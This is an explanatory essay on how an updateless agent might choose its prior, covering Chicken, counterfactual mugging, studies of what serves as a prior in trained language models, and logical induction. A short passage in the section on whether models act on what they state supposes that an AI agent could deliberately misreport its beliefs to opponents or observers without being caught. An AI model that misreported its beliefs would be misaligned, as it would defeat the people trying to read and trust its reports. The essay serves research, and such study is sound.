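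If the agent had a principle for setting its prior, it would not have to reconstruct its past. One such principle is the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to cases that one has no reason to tell apart. Macé and colleagues use it as an example, though they admit it is unrealistic. An agent that considers only predictors and crazy drivers gives each a probability of 1/2, and so it swerves.

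Two agents that apply this principle to the same list of cases will get the same prior, which is a large part of its appeal. For a die, the list is obvious, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls giving each face 1/6 the "natural assignment". For drivers, the list depends on how the agent divides them. If it distinguishes ten kinds of predictor by the method they use and lumps all crazy drivers together, it has eleven cases. It then gives a crazy driver a probability of 1/11, about 9%, and dares.

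If an agent prefers simple hypotheses, as AIXI does, its prior depends on a programming language instead of a list of cases. Under the usual rule, a hypothesis loses half its weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. The program for the crazy driver, who always dares, should be short. If it is four bits shorter than the program for a predictor, the crazy driver gets 16 times the predictor's weight, or 94% of the total, and the agent swerves. In a language with a built-in instruction for prediction, the predictor's program might be four bits shorter instead. The crazy driver would then get about 6%, and the agent would dare.

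Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, argues that a prior held before any observation is supposed to represent total ignorance, but anyone who inspected this one could infer which machine, and hence which language, it was built on. Dai asks where that information came from. For humans, one might answer that evolution built useful information into our genes. Dai replies that we can trust such an inherited prior only as far as evolution resembles Bayesian updating, and that evolution then needs its own prior, which also has to represent total ignorance.

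Demski discusses a different kind of principle, which he credits to Scott Garrabrant and a writer called Diffractor. It treats the hypotheses in the prior as parties to a negotiation and derives their weights from a fair bargain. His toy example is a shorter version of the weekly mugging, in which the agent has $500 and Omega asks at most five times. Demski picks the number of agreements that maximises the product of the final wealth in the two branches:

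| Times the agent pays | Wealth if the coin favours it | Wealth if it doesn't | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

So the agent pays twice and then stops. An agent that valued money linearly and had a fixed prior would strictly prefer either to pay every time or never to pay, unless its prior for the favourable result were exactly 1/101. Unlike a fixed 50% prior, bargaining might therefore limit how much an agent sacrifices for any one possibility.

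Demski calls the idea hand-wavy and lists finding a sensible version of it as an open problem. One difficulty is that the agent in the branch where it pays Omega gains nothing from the deal, so it has no reason to agree. Chicken has the same problem. In the world with the crazy driver, daring only does harm, so if the agent swerves when negotiations fail, the agent in that world has no reason to accept anything else.

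### The designers' prior

If the agent is an AI, its designers could give it their own prior. Demski's dialogue considers this option, assuming the designers already have a correct statement of human values and a working updateless agent to pursue them, so they only have to pick the prior. The opponent says they should use exactly their own. He argues that a broader prior would lead the AI to sacrifice human interests for worlds that humans don't believe in, while a prior that included too much information would lead it to pass up trade-offs that humans would endorse, such as paying Omega after a coin has landed the wrong way.

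But people don't know their own prior precisely. Suppose they have narrowed it down to two candidates, P₁ and P₂, and a superintelligent AI will be able to tell which is theirs. It is in fact P₁, and P₂ is so bad that even an AI that gave the two equal weight would cause what P₁ counts as a catastrophe. The opponent agrees that the AI should update on which candidate is correct. Demski then applies the same conclusion to the designers, who are also still finding out which prior they want to use and so should not be updateless about it either.

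In Chicken, suppose P₁ gives a 5% chance of a crazy driver and P₂ gives a 30% chance. An AI that averages them gets 17.5% and swerves, although it would dare under the prior its designers hold.

A commenter doubted that the AI needs to abandon updatelessness to learn which prior is the human one. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation would reveal which is which. An ordinary updateless AI will run the computation and open the right envelope. If it has no time, it will leave both shut, since opening one at random loses $4,950 on average. Demski replied that this method fails if the prior contains "nosy neighbors", the hypotheses described earlier that give weight to what the agent does in worlds where they are false.

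The strict predictors in Chicken create the same obstacle, even without any odd values. "Dare if P₁ turns out to be the human prior" is not a rule to dare no matter what the agent learns, so the predictors would dare against an agent that followed it. The agent is therefore left with the averaged prior, and it swerves.

Designers who try to write down their own prior face the same questions as the agent. They have to decide whether they mean today's beliefs, earlier ones or an ur-prior, and whose beliefs count when people disagree. Demski thinks they are uncertain about which beliefs they endorse, and that it is subtly wrong to describe this as uncertainty about what they believe. If he is right, measuring human beliefs more precisely would not be enough to settle the prior.

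### Probability as a measure of concern

In his 2009 post, Dai considers four accounts of what the probabilities of possible worlds are. On the first, only one world is real and the probabilities are beliefs about which one it is. On the second, all of them are real and the probabilities are beliefs about which one the agent is in. On the third, some worlds are more real than others. On the fourth, all of them are real and the probabilities measure how much the agent cares about each. All four involve something arbitrary, but Dai leans towards the fourth because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

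This account suits updateless agents in particular. Only the product of a world's weight and its payoff affects such an agent's choices. If its designers multiplied every payoff in the crazy driver's world by four and divided that world's weight by four, the agent would rank policies as before. So nobody could tell from its behaviour whether it thinks crazy drivers are rare or just cares little about what happens when it meets one. An updateful agent's weights change with evidence, so they look more like beliefs.

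In the example, an agent that cares equally about the two worlds swerves. One that cares 19 times as much about the world with the predictor dares, even if it has no opinion about which world is more likely.

One commenter worried that this would allow wishful thinking. If there is no fact about which weights are right, an agent could put them all on worlds where everything goes well. An agent that gave no weight to crazy drivers would always dare, expect a payoff of 0, and crash whenever it met one. A defender of the view replied that people don't actually have such weights. They care about other worlds too, and they don't adopt convenient weights for the same reason they don't change their utility function to make everything infinitely good. He asked whether the critic would put all his money into lottery tickets if he were given a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real.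 If not, the defender said, the critic already cares more about simple worlds. The critic called this a good point and said he would have to think about it.

The reply explains why people don't choose wishful weights. It is less helpful to an agent that has not yet settled its weights, because it appeals to concerns the agent already has. Dai also acknowledged that the move adds another hard problem to the pile called "values", where it may never be solved. In a later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he raises a similar doubt about reasoning from one's own existence as an observer. Updateless decision theory treats the rival approaches to such reasoning as different preferences, and Dai asks whether that is right and where those preferences come from.

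### The dispute over a correct prior

The table gives the chance of a crazy driver under each proposal, with the policy that follows.

| Source of the prior | Chance of a crazy driver | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Today's beliefs | 5% | Always dare |
| An earlier day's beliefs | 5% after 18 drivers, 12.5% after 38 | Depends on the day |
| Beliefs without evidence | 50% or 9% | Depends on the ur-prior |
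| Indifference | 50% with two cases, 9% with eleven | Depends on the list of cases |
| Simplicity | 94% or 6% | Depends on the language |
| The designers' beliefs | 5% or 30%, averaging 17.5% | Depends on what the AI may learn |
| The agent's values | Whatever weight it gives that world | Depends on what it cares about |

If the agent uses its current beliefs, it gets a definite prior without a further choice, though which prior it gets depends on when it decides. Every other option requires a further choice, and Demski, Soto and Dai disagree about whether anything could make one of those choices correct.

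Demski thinks updateless agents need a standard for priors that goes beyond both opinion and accuracy. *Probability is Subjectively Objective* outlines the subjective view, on which uncertainty about a coin is a fact about someone's mind, not about the coin. On this view no coin is "really fair", since each toss lands one way or the other. If accuracy were all that mattered, the best prior for the mugging would give probability 1 to the way the coin in fact landed, and an agent with that prior would refuse to pay. So anyone who thinks the agent should pay has to say that 50% is the right prior in some other sense.

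Demski calls such a standard "subjectively objective." In his rough version, a toss is fair if he can naturally see it as part of a sequence whose results approach even odds and contain no other pattern he could exploit with his limited intelligence.

That works well for coins, but for other questions the agent must decide which sequence to use. About 4% of the 98 drivers in the example were crazy, and at that rate daring is the better choice. But 20% of the nineteenth through thirty-eighth drivers were crazy, and at that rate swerving is better. Demski's ban on exploitable patterns would count against pooling all 98 drivers if that cluster reflected a real pattern, but the agent has to judge whether it did.

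Soto considers the choice of prior arbitrary in an important sense. An agent can't know the correct prior in advance, so it has to extrapolate from what it happens to have observed. He also thinks the agent can't safely wait until it has learned which beliefs it endorses. What it endorses is a fact about the world like any other, and another agent might punish it for letting its actions depend on that fact. No rule for when such dependence is safe holds regardless of what one believes.

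To keep the theory clean, Demski is willing to assume that nobody punishes this kind of learning, provided that the theory still gives fairly sane results when somebody does. He would also have the agent accept only some of Omega's repeated offers, to get part of the benefit of updatelessness without giving up too much in any one branch. Soto answered that the agent still has to choose between learning and commitment in each decision. He would rather study which ways of learning are safe for humans in their actual surroundings than look for a general formula. This seems right as a criticism of a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that all priors are equally good, since almost anyone with experience of drivers would consider the wishful prior that ignores crazy drivers a bad one.

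Dai leaves the question to philosophy. He has mostly stopped working on decision theory and now works on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. His position allows that a correct prior may exist, but it gives an agent that must decide today no way to find it.

The dispute also affects whether agents can coordinate. Meacham suggests that if there were one correct ur-prior and everyone used it, an agent could evaluate a single grand strategy covering every possible agent and then carry out its own part. Soto has read no convincing argument that most superintelligences would arrive at beliefs that let them coordinate well. Two agents that each put the chance of a crazy driver at 5% would both commit to daring no matter what. If they met, each would be the crazy driver the other had thought unlikely, and both would get −10.

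## What in a trained system could serve as its prior

The two agents that crash because each gave the other a 5% chance of being crazy at least know which number they committed from. A trained neural network has weights where those agents have a list of beliefs, and people who speak of its prior may mean any of four things:

- its *training distribution*, which is how often each kind of task came up in training;
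- its *training bias*, the tendency of an architecture and a training method to produce one network and not another when both would score equally well;
- the probabilities it *states or acts on* when someone gives it a question or a decision;
- its *as-if prior*, a prior that would make its behaviour optimal, whether or not the network represents it.

These candidate priors can give different values for the same probability. A driving network that encountered crazy drivers in 5% of its training episodes might output 12% when asked how common they are, and might drive in a way that would be optimal only if they made up more than 20% of all drivers.

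### Training as the choice of a policy

In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a network's weights to raise its average reward over a collection of tasks. Let D(τ) be the share of training episodes that come from task τ, and let V(π, τ) be the average reward that policy π earns in that task. The training objective is then

J(π) = Σ D(τ) × V(π, τ).

This is the sum that an updateless agent maximises, with training shares in place of prior probabilities. A network with fixed weights has a response to every possible input, so it defines a complete policy. The network with the highest J therefore follows the policy that an updateless agent with prior D would choose.

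In most tasks this makes no difference, because an updating agent would choose the same policy wherever the world responds only to what the agent actually does. To see the difference, suppose a developer turns the counterfactual mugging into a training task. In half of the episodes the coin lands heads, and the network sees a request for $100 and pays or refuses. In the other half the coin lands tails and the network sees no request. The developer works out how likely it would have been to pay on heads and awards it that fraction of $1,000. A network that pays with probability *x* earns an average of

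½ × $1,000 × *x* − ½ × $100 × *x* = $450 × *x*,

so the best network always pays. If tails came up in fewer than 1 in 11 episodes, the best network would always refuse, so the training distribution plays the part of the prior.

But training doesn't try every possible network, and whether it finds the best one depends on how it assigns credit. If the developer ran many complete networks, scored each on all of its episodes and kept the one with the highest score, that network would pay. Most reinforcement learning instead credits individual actions with the rewards that follow them. On heads, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. On tails, the network takes no action, so no action gets credit for the $1,000. This kind of training teaches the network to refuse, even if tails comes up in 99% of episodes.

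The result reverses if, on tails, the developer finds out what the network would do by showing it the same request and records its answer as an ordinary action. The network can't tell the two kinds of request apart. Paying earns $1,000 half of the time and costs $100 the other half, an average gain of $450, so training reinforces it. Two developers could therefore use the same coin and prizes but train opposite policies, because only one of them recorded the simulated answer as an action.

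If a person or another AI sets the reward, that overseer's reasoning matters too. *Approval-directed agency* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies agents that maximise a score from an overseer. When the overseer bases the score on expected utility, the agent is guided by both the decision theory it uses to choose its actions and the one the overseer uses to evaluate them. An overseer who judged the payment from the standpoint before the toss would use their own even odds to score it at $450, and so teach the network to pay.

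Even where training does maximise J, the share of each situation in J need not match anyone's beliefs, because developers choose training tasks to give useful practice. Suppose crazy drivers make up 1% of real traffic, and a developer raises their share to 20% in training. In the game of Chicken with strict predictors, maximising J then means swerving whenever the other driver dares, since 20% is above the threshold of 1/10. At the true share of 1%, the best policy is always to dare. Language models also have several training distributions, because developers train them first on text and then on tasks with rewards. In the text stage, the model learns to predict the next word and receives nothing that could serve as a payoff.

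### Learning against opponents that respond to the policy

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) worked out what a large class of reinforcement learners do when the environment responds to their policy as well as their actions. In one of their examples, a company lets a self-driving test car choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Careful days may well look better, because other drivers don't know which kind of day it is. Once many careful cars are on the road and people know how they behave, drivers start to cut them off, and the cars lose time and some of the safety benefit.

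*Value-based* learners estimate the reward that each action will bring in each state, and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues proved that if such an agent settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be *ratifiable*. This means that every action the agent takes is the best one available, given that the agent has this policy.

Newcomb's problem shows how this can reduce what an agent earns. A predictor has filled an opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone, while a transparent box always holds a smaller prize. In Bell and colleagues' version, an agent that takes only the opaque box with probability *x* earns 10 × *x* on average when it takes that box alone, and 10 × *x* + 5 when it takes both. Taking both is better by 5 whatever *x* is, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both, which earns 5, whereas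 always taking only the opaque box earns 10.

The theorem has the same consequence in Chicken. Suppose 5% of the drivers in training are crazy and always dare, while the rest are predictors, who dare with whatever probability the network would swerve in reply. If the network always dared, it would average −0.5 per game. But the crazy drivers ensure that it keeps meeting drivers who have dared, and each time it loses 1 by swerving and 10 by daring. It can therefore settle only on swerving. The predictors then dare too, and the network gets −1 in every game.

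An updateless agent that took the training distribution as its prior would always dare. Bell and colleagues point out that the best policy in these environments depends on how often the agent starts in each state, unlike in the standard model of reinforcement learning. The value-based learner ignores this dependence and learns to swerve whether crazy drivers make up 5% or 0.5% of its training.

The theorem applies only to agents that keep trying every action. Without that assumption, Bell and colleagues prove only a weaker condition, which every policy that never randomises satisfies, including always taking one box. An agent that started by always taking one box and never experimented could therefore continue to do so. An earlier experiment also had a different result. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) put simple learners in a robot version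 of Newcomb's problem and reported that they learned the solution with the highest expected utility. It found that what the experimenters rewarded, and how, mattered most, which fits the two versions of the mugging task.

Some learners may never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues simulated a form of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent chooses each move as often as the agent does, and a loss lowers the reward by ten times as much as a win raises it. The agents cycled among the three moves, and each cycle took longer than the last. If a developer stopped training such an agent, its policy would depend on when training stopped, and so would any prior that one might read into the policy.

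Developers commonly train language models with methods that adjust the policy directly, which Bell and colleagues did not study. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a 2026 LessWrong post, reports an experiment with one such method on the language model Kimi K2.6. The model played a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each copy gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. The experimenters sampled 16 answers to each prompt, graded each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average.

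Suppose eight of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperating answer then averages −1/15 and a defecting one 16/15, so training reinforces defection. But a model that always cooperated would earn 1 every time, and one that always defected would earn 0. The grading treats the other 15 answers as fixed, although all 16 come from the same weights and reinforcing one changes the others too.

After 70 steps of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. On 130 questions from DTBench, a benchmark that Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and two changed the other way. The experimenters caution that they simplified the set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and that developers are very unlikely to train models on anything so direct.

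For comparison, the experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred. Both chose functional decision theory, which is closely related to updateless decision theory, in 100 of 100 samples. This preference doesn't determine the prior, since even a convinced updateless agent refuses to pay the mugger if it gives tails a probability of 5%. Such answers also depend on the wording. Kimi never called cooperating with a twin irrational before training, but called it irrational in 18 of 20 samples afterwards. Yet when asked whether LessWrong, where most people favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in this game, Kimi never answered yes, either before or after training.

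### Networks that behave like Bayesian reasoners

A network can acquire a prior from training without anyone writing one down. Suppose a developer trains a network with a memory to predict whether the next driver will be crazy. For each training sequence, the developer draws the share of crazy drivers at random, with every value equally likely. To get the best average accuracy score, the network must follow the same rule as the agent in the previous section, answering 50% before it has seen any drivers and 5% after it has seen 98, four of them crazy.

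Researchers call this kind of training *meta-learning*, because the network learns how to learn within each sequence. An earlier theoretical study argued that it rewards Bayes-optimal behaviour, meaning the behaviour with the highest expected score for the given distribution of tasks. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this claim on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones, and their computations were similar enough for one system to approximately simulate the other. Mikulik and colleagues also showed that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of this training, so further training does not change them.

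This is the clearest case of a prior in a trained system. The experimenters know the task distribution because they chose it, and in the example they could find the network's starting belief by giving it an empty record. But the result doesn't show which belief the network would commit from. Prediction and bandit tasks respond only to what the agent does, so updateless and updateful agents behave identically in them. The driving network can produce both the 50% and the 5%, and nothing in its training determined which it should use when replying to a predictor.

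Such a prior is also only as broad as the training tasks. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew the uncertainty, whereas people tend to be more careful when they realise how little they know. The paper changes the training to make agents sensitive to this kind of ignorance. Such an agent may have no single prior. Suppose it would rather bet on red from an urn it knows is half red and half black than from an urn with an unknown mix, and likewise for black. Its probability of drawing red from the unknown urn would then have to be both below and above one half.

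Language models also learn from examples within a prompt, and many researchers have proposed that this *in-context learning* is approximately Bayesian too. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) used this idea to extract priors from GPT-4. The experiments ran 100 chains of prompts, in which the model's prediction from the data in one prompt shaped the data in the next. For a Bayesian agent, the answers in such a chain eventually become random draws from its prior, whatever data the chain began with.

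Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the assumption behind this method. When the order of the observations carries no information, a Bayesian agent cannot expect its forecast to drift in a particular direction. For example, the agent that gives the next driver a 5% chance of being crazy will give the driver after that a 6/101 chance if the next one is crazy and a 5/101 chance if not. Weighted by the agent's probabilities of 5% and 95%, these forecasts average exactly 5%.

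Falck and colleagues found violations of this property, called the martingale property, in three experiments and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. If they are right, the chains might still converge, but not necessarily to a prior that explains the model's other predictions. Both studies date from 2024, so they are better evidence of how difficult the measurement is than of how current models behave.

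The prior that a model describes may also differ from the one it uses. *AutoElicit* (2024) tries to compare the two. To recover the prior in use, it collects the model's predictions for a range of inputs, fits a simple rule to them, such as a linear one, and examines how the fitted parameters vary. This works only to the extent that the model was following a rule of that form.

### What training leaves open

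Suppose every driver in training swerves. Two networks drive straight every time and earn 0, the best possible score. The first would swerve if another driver drove straight, and the second would not. No amount of such training can distinguish them, but a predictor would drive straight against the first and swerve for the second.

Which of the two networks the developer gets depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and the way in which training adjusts them. One can express this training bias as a probability. If a developer trained 1,000 networks from different random starts and 700 of them would dare, the bias gives daring a probability of 70%. (Saying that training favours simple networks only moves the question to the measure of simplicity, as it did for priors built on a programming language.)

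This is a distribution over policies, but an updateless agent needs one over worlds. The 700 networks may have no beliefs about crazy drivers at all, including that they are rare. The bias can therefore determine which commitments a network has without giving it a prior from which to choose them. This may happen often in commitment races, because an agent whose threat works never has to carry it out, so training may seldom exercise the replies that matter most to a predictor.

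### The probabilities a model states

Asking the model requires deciding which output counts as its answer, even though it looks more direct. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) notes that a language model has no single probability for an answer. The probabilities it gives to the first piece of an answer can favor a different answer from the one it would write out in full. An answer's probability is also split among its different phrasings, and some answer labels get extra probability regardless of what they stand for.

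Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, examined whether the written probabilities of seven current models fit together. In one type of question, the model reads reports about a claim along with the track records of the sources behind them. In separate conversations, it then gives the probability of the claim, the probability that a certain source is careful, and the probability of the claim if that source is careful and if it is careless. Probability theory requires that

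P(claim) = P(careful) × P(claim | careful) + P(careless) × P(claim | careless).

Potash measured the gap between the two sides in log-odds, a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, less than two percentage points for each. It was 0.26 for both Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

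Some questions came in three wordings, so Potash could separate random variation from lasting inconsistency. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Claude Haiku, Gemini and DeepSeek V4-Pro had gaps of 0.27 to 0.35 that persisted across wordings. Gaps that large could change the policy in Chicken. If a model puts the probability of a crazy driver at 8.5% when asked directly and has a gap of 0.35, it will get about 11.6% by working through the cases, and the two answers fall on opposite sides of the 10% threshold.

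The models were most consistent on synthetic questions that stated every number, where no model's average gap between its own answers exceeded 0.055. They were least consistent when they had to turn verbal evidence about several linked claims into probabilities, with gaps of 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku. An agent estimating how often other AIs give in to threats would probably have to rely on this kind of verbal evidence. Consistent answers can also be inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers missed the true probabilities by 0.34 on average, about four times the gap between its own answers.

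Reading beliefs from inside the network has not produced coherent probabilities either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes (small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input) to estimate how a model's beliefs would change if it accepted a further statement. It checked these estimates against four inequalities that coherent beliefs must satisfy. No model met all four in more than 0.206% of cases in any subject area. The test counts any violation larger than a rounding error as a failure, so estimates that fail it could still be close to coherent.

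### Whether models act on what they state

Even coherent probabilities would be of little use as a prior if the model's decisions didn't depend on them. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this connection in nine language models. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they collected three probability judgments and 13 decisions, then tested whether a single number inferred from some of these outputs could predict the others.

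For the most capable models, predictions from the single number ranked the outputs correctly in about 80 to 95% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, one plain question about the probability captured over 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models were harder to predict, and they often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt presented the action as a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models for which Smolin and Wilder report this comparison.

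These results make it reasonable to say that a capable model has beliefs about a case. But those beliefs already include the evidence in the prompt, and no outcome in the experiments depended on what the model would have done in some other case. The model's beliefs are therefore closer to an updateful agent's posterior than to a prior for choosing policies.

Smolin and Wilder also found that the beliefs shift as the model reasons. They had two models reason about the same case five times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. This matters if a model becomes updateless at the end of its reasoning. Suppose two copies have the same weights and read the same prompt, but one puts the probability of a crazy driver at 5% and the other at 15%. The first copy would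 commit to daring and the second to swerving.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test. If a stated probability includes all of a model's information about whether a patient is ill, the model's diagnosis should not help an observer predict the illness any better. The test covered four medical tasks with Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5. In all 16 combinations of task and model setup, the diagnosis contained information that the stated probability left out. Adding the diagnosis reduced the error in predicting the illness by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5 or 6% for the others, with wide margins of uncertainty.

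Passing the test would not prove that a model had reported its beliefs honestly, since Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport them without being caught. An agent in a commitment race might have a reason to misreport them, because opponents who believe it considers crazy drivers rare will expect it to dare.

Stakes can also distort the probability a model states. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, asked six small models for probabilities in 200 cases from 20 datasets. They then kept the evidence the same and changed only the penalties for the two possible errors and the description of the decision. The models changed their probabilities once payoffs appeared and chose actions that contradicted the probabilities they had just given.

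The researchers then trained each model to keep its original probability and take the action that followed from it. This made the models substantially more coherent, including on subjects they had not trained on. The researchers deliberately left the original probability uncorrected, so a model with a poor estimate learns to act on it more consistently.

Games against an opponent can expose larger errors. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) had language models play a game with hidden information and state their beliefs separately from their moves. One model was right in only 1 of the 62 cases where it captured a piece with high stated confidence. Four other set-ups showed a weaker form of the problem. A model with this fault can still win, so the game results alone would not show that its beliefs were wrong.

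### Reading a prior off behaviour

If statements are unreliable, an observer might try to infer an agent's prior from what it does. Suppose an updateless agent always dares against drivers who might be crazy. Let *c* be its prior probability of a crazy driver and let K be what a crash costs it, on a scale where swerving for a driver who dares costs 1. In the game with strict predictors, the threshold of 1/10 becomes 1/K, so the agent's behaviour reveals only that

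*c* × K < 1.

An agent with *c* = 0.05 and K = 10 has a product of 0.5, and one with *c* = 0.3 and K = 3 has a product of 0.9. Both always dare, so watching more games at the same stakes cannot distinguish them, even though the second agent considers crazy drivers six times as common as the first does.

The difference affects behavior when circumstances change. If a new fine adds 2 to the cost of every crash, the products become 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the first agent still dares and the second now swerves. Someone who had watched both for years but settled on the wrong prior for one of them would mispredict its next policy.

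An experimenter could learn more by varying the stakes. Making a crash twice as bad would bring the first agent to the point of giving way, which shows that its product is 0.5. But the same change would bring an agent with *c* = 0.25 and K = 2 to that point too. An increasing fine could distinguish the two agents, provided the experimenter knew how much each agent minded the fine in the world where it crashes. Choices alone can't establish this, for the reason given with Dai's account of probability as concern.

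Reading a prior off behaviour also requires an assumption about the agent's decision theory. An updateful agent that sees the other driver dare knows that it will crash if it dares too. If it dares anyway, it must consider crashing less bad than swerving, and its behaviour isn't evidence of how common it thought crazy drivers were. An observer could also mistake the value-based learner, which learned to swerve when 5% of the drivers in training were crazy, for an updateless agent. If the observer knew that the learner loses 10 in a crash, they would conclude that its prior for crazy drivers was at least 10%. If the same kind of learner refused the mugger, the observer would conclude that its prior for tails was at most 1/11, even if tails had come up in half of its training episodes.

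Researchers can rule out some of these readings by limiting the preferences they attribute to the agent. Yamin, Tang and colleagues let an agent's utility depend on its action and on the true state of the world, but not on the evidence it has seen. Without this restriction, they point out, any behaviour would count as rational, because it could be explained by a preference for doing whatever the agent does after each piece of evidence.

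Another approach is to tell the model what its utilities are. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this in tasks where the experimenters also know the correct posterior. But it cites an earlier finding that language models tend to revert to their own preferences instead of using the ones a user specifies. Suppose an experimenter tells a model that it loses 10 units of utility in a crash, but the model acts as if it loses 3. If its prior for crazy drivers is 30%, it will always dare, and the experimenter will conclude that its prior is below 10%.

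## Logical uncertainty: there is no state before all thinking

An agent that wants to recover its prior can try to set aside what it has observed, but conclusions it reached by reasoning alone are harder to set aside. This matters because Omega can use a distant digit of pi instead of a coin for the mugging.

Suppose that if the trillionth digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent $1,000, provided the agent would have paid the $100 had it been even. (Omega can ask for a random number before explaining the game and use the digit in that position, to show that it didn't pick a digit it already knew.) An agent that hasn't calculated the digit has no reason to favour odd or even, so the policy of paying is worth $450 to it, just as with the coin. Once it has calculated that the digit is even, paying only loses $100. The agent has thought for longer but observed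 nothing new, and to keep paying it needs a prior from before it did the calculation.

Omega can find out what the agent would have done after a different coin flip by showing a copy of the agent the other side of the coin, but a copy shown a false digit of pi could calculate the real one and notice the deception. Omega can avoid this problem by making its prediction before anyone can calculate the digit, and then nobody has to imagine a world in which pi is different. It estimates the probability *q* that the agent will pay if the digit turns out to be even. Later, when everyone can calculate the digit, Omega asks for the $100 if it is even and pays $1,000 with probability *q* if it is odd.

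### Why standard probability can't describe this prior

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons we might not know what a computer will output. We might not know its input, which could depend on a coin toss we haven't seen, or we might know the program and the input but not have worked out the result. Thinking harder helps only in the second case, which is an example of *logical uncertainty*.

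Probability theory does not allow this second kind. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A provable statement follows from any statement, so if the trillionth digit is even, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is even. An agent that is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be certain that the digit is even, even if it has not calculated it.

A prior that obeyed this rule would give an odd digit a probability *p* of either 1 or 0. By the mugging formula, $1,100 × *p* − $100, paying would be worth either $1,000 or −$100. If the digit was even, the agent would refuse, as if it had calculated the digit first. Omega could foresee this and would set *q* close to zero, so the agent would also get almost nothing when the digit was odd.

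The usual argument for obeying the rules of probability is that an agent which breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that a bookmaker can construct such bets by knowing just one mathematical fact that the agent doesn't. The agent would have to know all of mathematics to be safe from every such bookmaker. Some earlier writers proposed applying the rule about implication only after the agent has proved the implication. That doesn't settle what probability the agent should assign before the proof, and the mugging depends on that probability.

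### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues' answer is the *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. It works like a stock market:

1. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a growing list of proved statements.
2. The inductor publishes prices for a finite number of statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%.
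3. Traders, which are themselves programs, respond to the day's prices by buying and selling shares.
4. The inductor must set its prices so that no trader able to run in a reasonable time (formally, polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm meeting the last condition exists for any such theorem prover.

The condition forces prices to improve. Suppose the inductor kept pricing "this digit of pi is even" at 70 cents for one distant digit after another. A trader could sell a share in each, collecting 70 cents every time and paying out $1 about half the time. It would make about $200 on 1,000 digits, and its profits would grow without limit. (To limit its possible losses, it would have to wait for the theorem prover to settle some digits before selling more shares.) The inductor must therefore move its prices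 towards 50 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits. Similarly, if the price of one statement swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price must eventually settle down.

An inductor can also learn how statements are related before it has computed which are true. If a program can't output both 0 and 1 for the same input, the inductor learns to give the claim that it outputs 0 and the claim that it outputs 1 prices that add up to no more than about $1, even if it hasn't had time to run the program.

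Garrabrant and colleagues consider their algorithm impractical. It uses computing power inefficiently, doesn't select which questions to work on, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run. The last limitation is the most serious for an agent choosing a prior. The condition forbids only unlimited profits, so an inductor's prices on any particular day, such as day 100, could be absurd without violating it.

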